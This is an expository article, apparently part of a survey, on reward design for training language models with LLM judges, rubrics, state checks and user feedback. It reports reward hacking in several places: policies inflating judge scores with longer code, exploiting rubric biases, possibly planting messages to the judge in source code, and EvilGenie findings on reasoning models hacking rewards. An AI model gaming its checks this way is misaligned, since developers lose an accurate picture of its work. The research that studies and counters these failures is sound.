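Web pages are a natural case for a paid judge. The Qwen team's static judges scored pages from screenshots and source code, using a checklist averaging 26 items per task. Across 671 tasks, their rankings of eight models had correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 with human rankings. But the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides such errors, but GRPO compares individual attempts at the same task, so it doesn't benefit from that averaging.

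During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised the static judges' scores. The team therefore built a judge that operates the page. A model plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser performs them and records what happens, and a judge scores the recording against the checklist. With this judge as the reward, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable.

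That result shows the interactive judge resisted one exploit in one run. The judge still receives the source code, so the policy can write messages to it in the code. The team's evidence from human graders comes from a different use of the judge, which was to select the best of four attempts as training examples. With that selection, the human evaluation score rose from 78 to 84. The rating on an automated benchmark rose by 36 points, but rescoring the same recordings could move a model's rating by 26 points.

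Judges that use written criteria, called rubrics, have a similar problem outside web design. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ random noise. The noise tends to average out, as random verifier errors do, but a policy can learn to increase $B$.

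A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original one, because the rubric omitted important faults. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random part of the criteria at each step. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The policy still receives no penalty for faults that the rubric never mentions.

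### Combining a state comparison with a judge

*Agent World Model* provides the most direct comparison of the options for agents. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with three rewards: a judge that read the record of the agent's actions, code that inspected the database and the final answer, and a judge that received both the record and the code's findings. Each cell gives the scores of the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in percent:

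| Reward | Function calls (BFCLv3) | Conversations (τ²-bench) | Real tool servers (MCP-Universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.9 / 53.8 / 61.3 | 15.8 / 26.4 / 36.7 | 6.2 / 6.7 / 8.4 |
| Judge alone | 51.9 / 55.5 / 65.4 | 15.7 / 26.4 / 31.0 | 6.7 / 10.6 / 10.6 |
| Code alone | 55.7 / 60.0 / 65.0 | 14.9 / 29.6 / 29.5 | 6.2 / 5.6 / 8.4 |
| Judge with the code's findings | 64.5 / 65.9 / 70.2 | 22.6 / 33.5 / 39.0 | 6.7 / 11.2 / 12.3 |

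The combination was best or tied for best everywhere. On the conversations, the largest model scored seven points lower after training with code alone than it did without training.

Two of their cases show what each part adds. In one, a tool behaved unexpectedly when the agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. Strict code would have reported a failure, but the record showed that the request had succeeded. In the other, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. The record looked fine because every later call succeeded, but the code found that the intended event was unchanged.

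The comparison is limited evidence against programs, because the judge compensated for faults that a developer could have repaired. GPT-5 wrote the environments and the checking code, and one model reviewer found bugs in 74% of 100 sampled environments, while another found them in 83%. The combined reward also gave 0.1 for partly completed tasks, while code alone gave only 0 or 1. In more carefully designed environments, Microsoft's ThinkingBox training improved an agent with rewards that came mostly from state comparisons.

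To test the judge's reliability, Wang and colleagues had three models judge 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8% of the attempts. This measures consistency but not accuracy, since a judge fooled by the same trick every time would also score high.

The judge cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts. At that price, judging the 100 million rollouts of Reflection AI's Beam would have cost roughly $180,000.

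### Judging patches without running them

Many repositories have no working test environment. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces test execution with a judge that explores the code. The judge receives the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it could break. Separate agents look for answers in the repository with read-only tools. The judge then scores the agent's patch from 0 to 1.

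On patches for SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless ranked a random correct patch above a random wrong one 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4. On a second collection, covering several programming languages, Dockerless did so 72.1% of the time. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a reward also depends on the judge's accuracy and calibration, which matter as much as its ability to select the best attempt.

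Zeng and colleagues then trained the same starting model with three rewards. The table gives the percentage of issues solved:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| A judge that doesn't explore the repository | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

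Dockerless did nearly as well as the tests, though neither reward improved the model much. The agent trained on tests also worked in a complete environment where it could run the project, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Dockerless still depends on tests, because Zeng and colleagues trained it on patches labeled by running tests and kept only examples in which the teacher model's verdict matched the test result. It can therefore evaluate patches in repositories where tests won't run, but it hasn't learned to reward anything that tests don't measure. If the training tests were over-strict, it may have learned to reject correct patches too. It also needs a reference patch, which an open-ended request doesn't have.

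A judge may not need to agree closely with tests to be useful for training. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored unfinished attempts against criteria derived from earlier successes and failures. Its scores agreed with the final test results on only 60% to 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the model trained on these scores solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on test results, and training used about half as many tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest combining the two signals, which evidently measure different things.

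### Long projects and vague requests

To judge whole programs, the Qwen team built an agent that turns the specification into a checklist and examines the finished repository. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some fixed the program's bugs before grading it or excused failing tests. The agent initially picked the best of up to four repositories on 57.9% of tasks. Successive changes to its instructions raised this to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules reduced it to 59.6%.

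The team used this agent to choose training examples, not to assign rewards. The trained model scored 23.5 with 9,139 examples chosen by the agent, 21.6 with the same number chosen at random, and 24.8 with all 19,050 available examples. The "best" repository was the one that scored highest on the original project's tests. The figures therefore show how well the agent predicts test results, but not how well it judges what the tests miss.

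When a request is vague, the user can say whether the result is what they wanted. The Qwen team had a model label 535,737 turns of conversation between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, the engineers rejected the assistant's work in 20.0% of turns and approved it in 3.5%. Training that made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations.

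This feedback comes from people who know what they asked for, but they can judge only the faults they notice. A user also usually sees only one attempt at a request, whereas GRPO works by comparing a group of attempts.

### Does any fixed reward survive a stronger policy?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy becomes more capable, so developers have to keep improving the verifier. The static web-page judges and the rubrics that policies exploited over long training both fit this claim. But the paper never compares a fixed verifier with an updated one on increasingly strong policies. For software tasks, it compares a behavior monitor that was updated during training only with having no monitor.

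The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program behaves as intended. This limit doesn't depend on how strong the policy is. A developer can avoid it by checking a finite result, such as one database, or by requiring a proof with each submission.

Taken literally, the claim is too broad. The Sudoku checker encodes all the rules, so a stronger policy can't find a wrong grid that passes unless it can tamper with the checker. The policy may eventually solve every puzzle, and the rewards will then provide no training signal. The Qwen team counts this saturation as a failure of the reward, but harder puzzles would fix it, and the same checker can grade them.

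A more capable model also doesn't always exploit a weak verifier more. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's reasoning models hacked rewards less often as they solved more problems, although Gabor and colleagues warn that the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks. The claim that capability increases exploitation is most convincing for partial tests and judges, because some wrong work already passes them and a stronger policy is more likely to find it.
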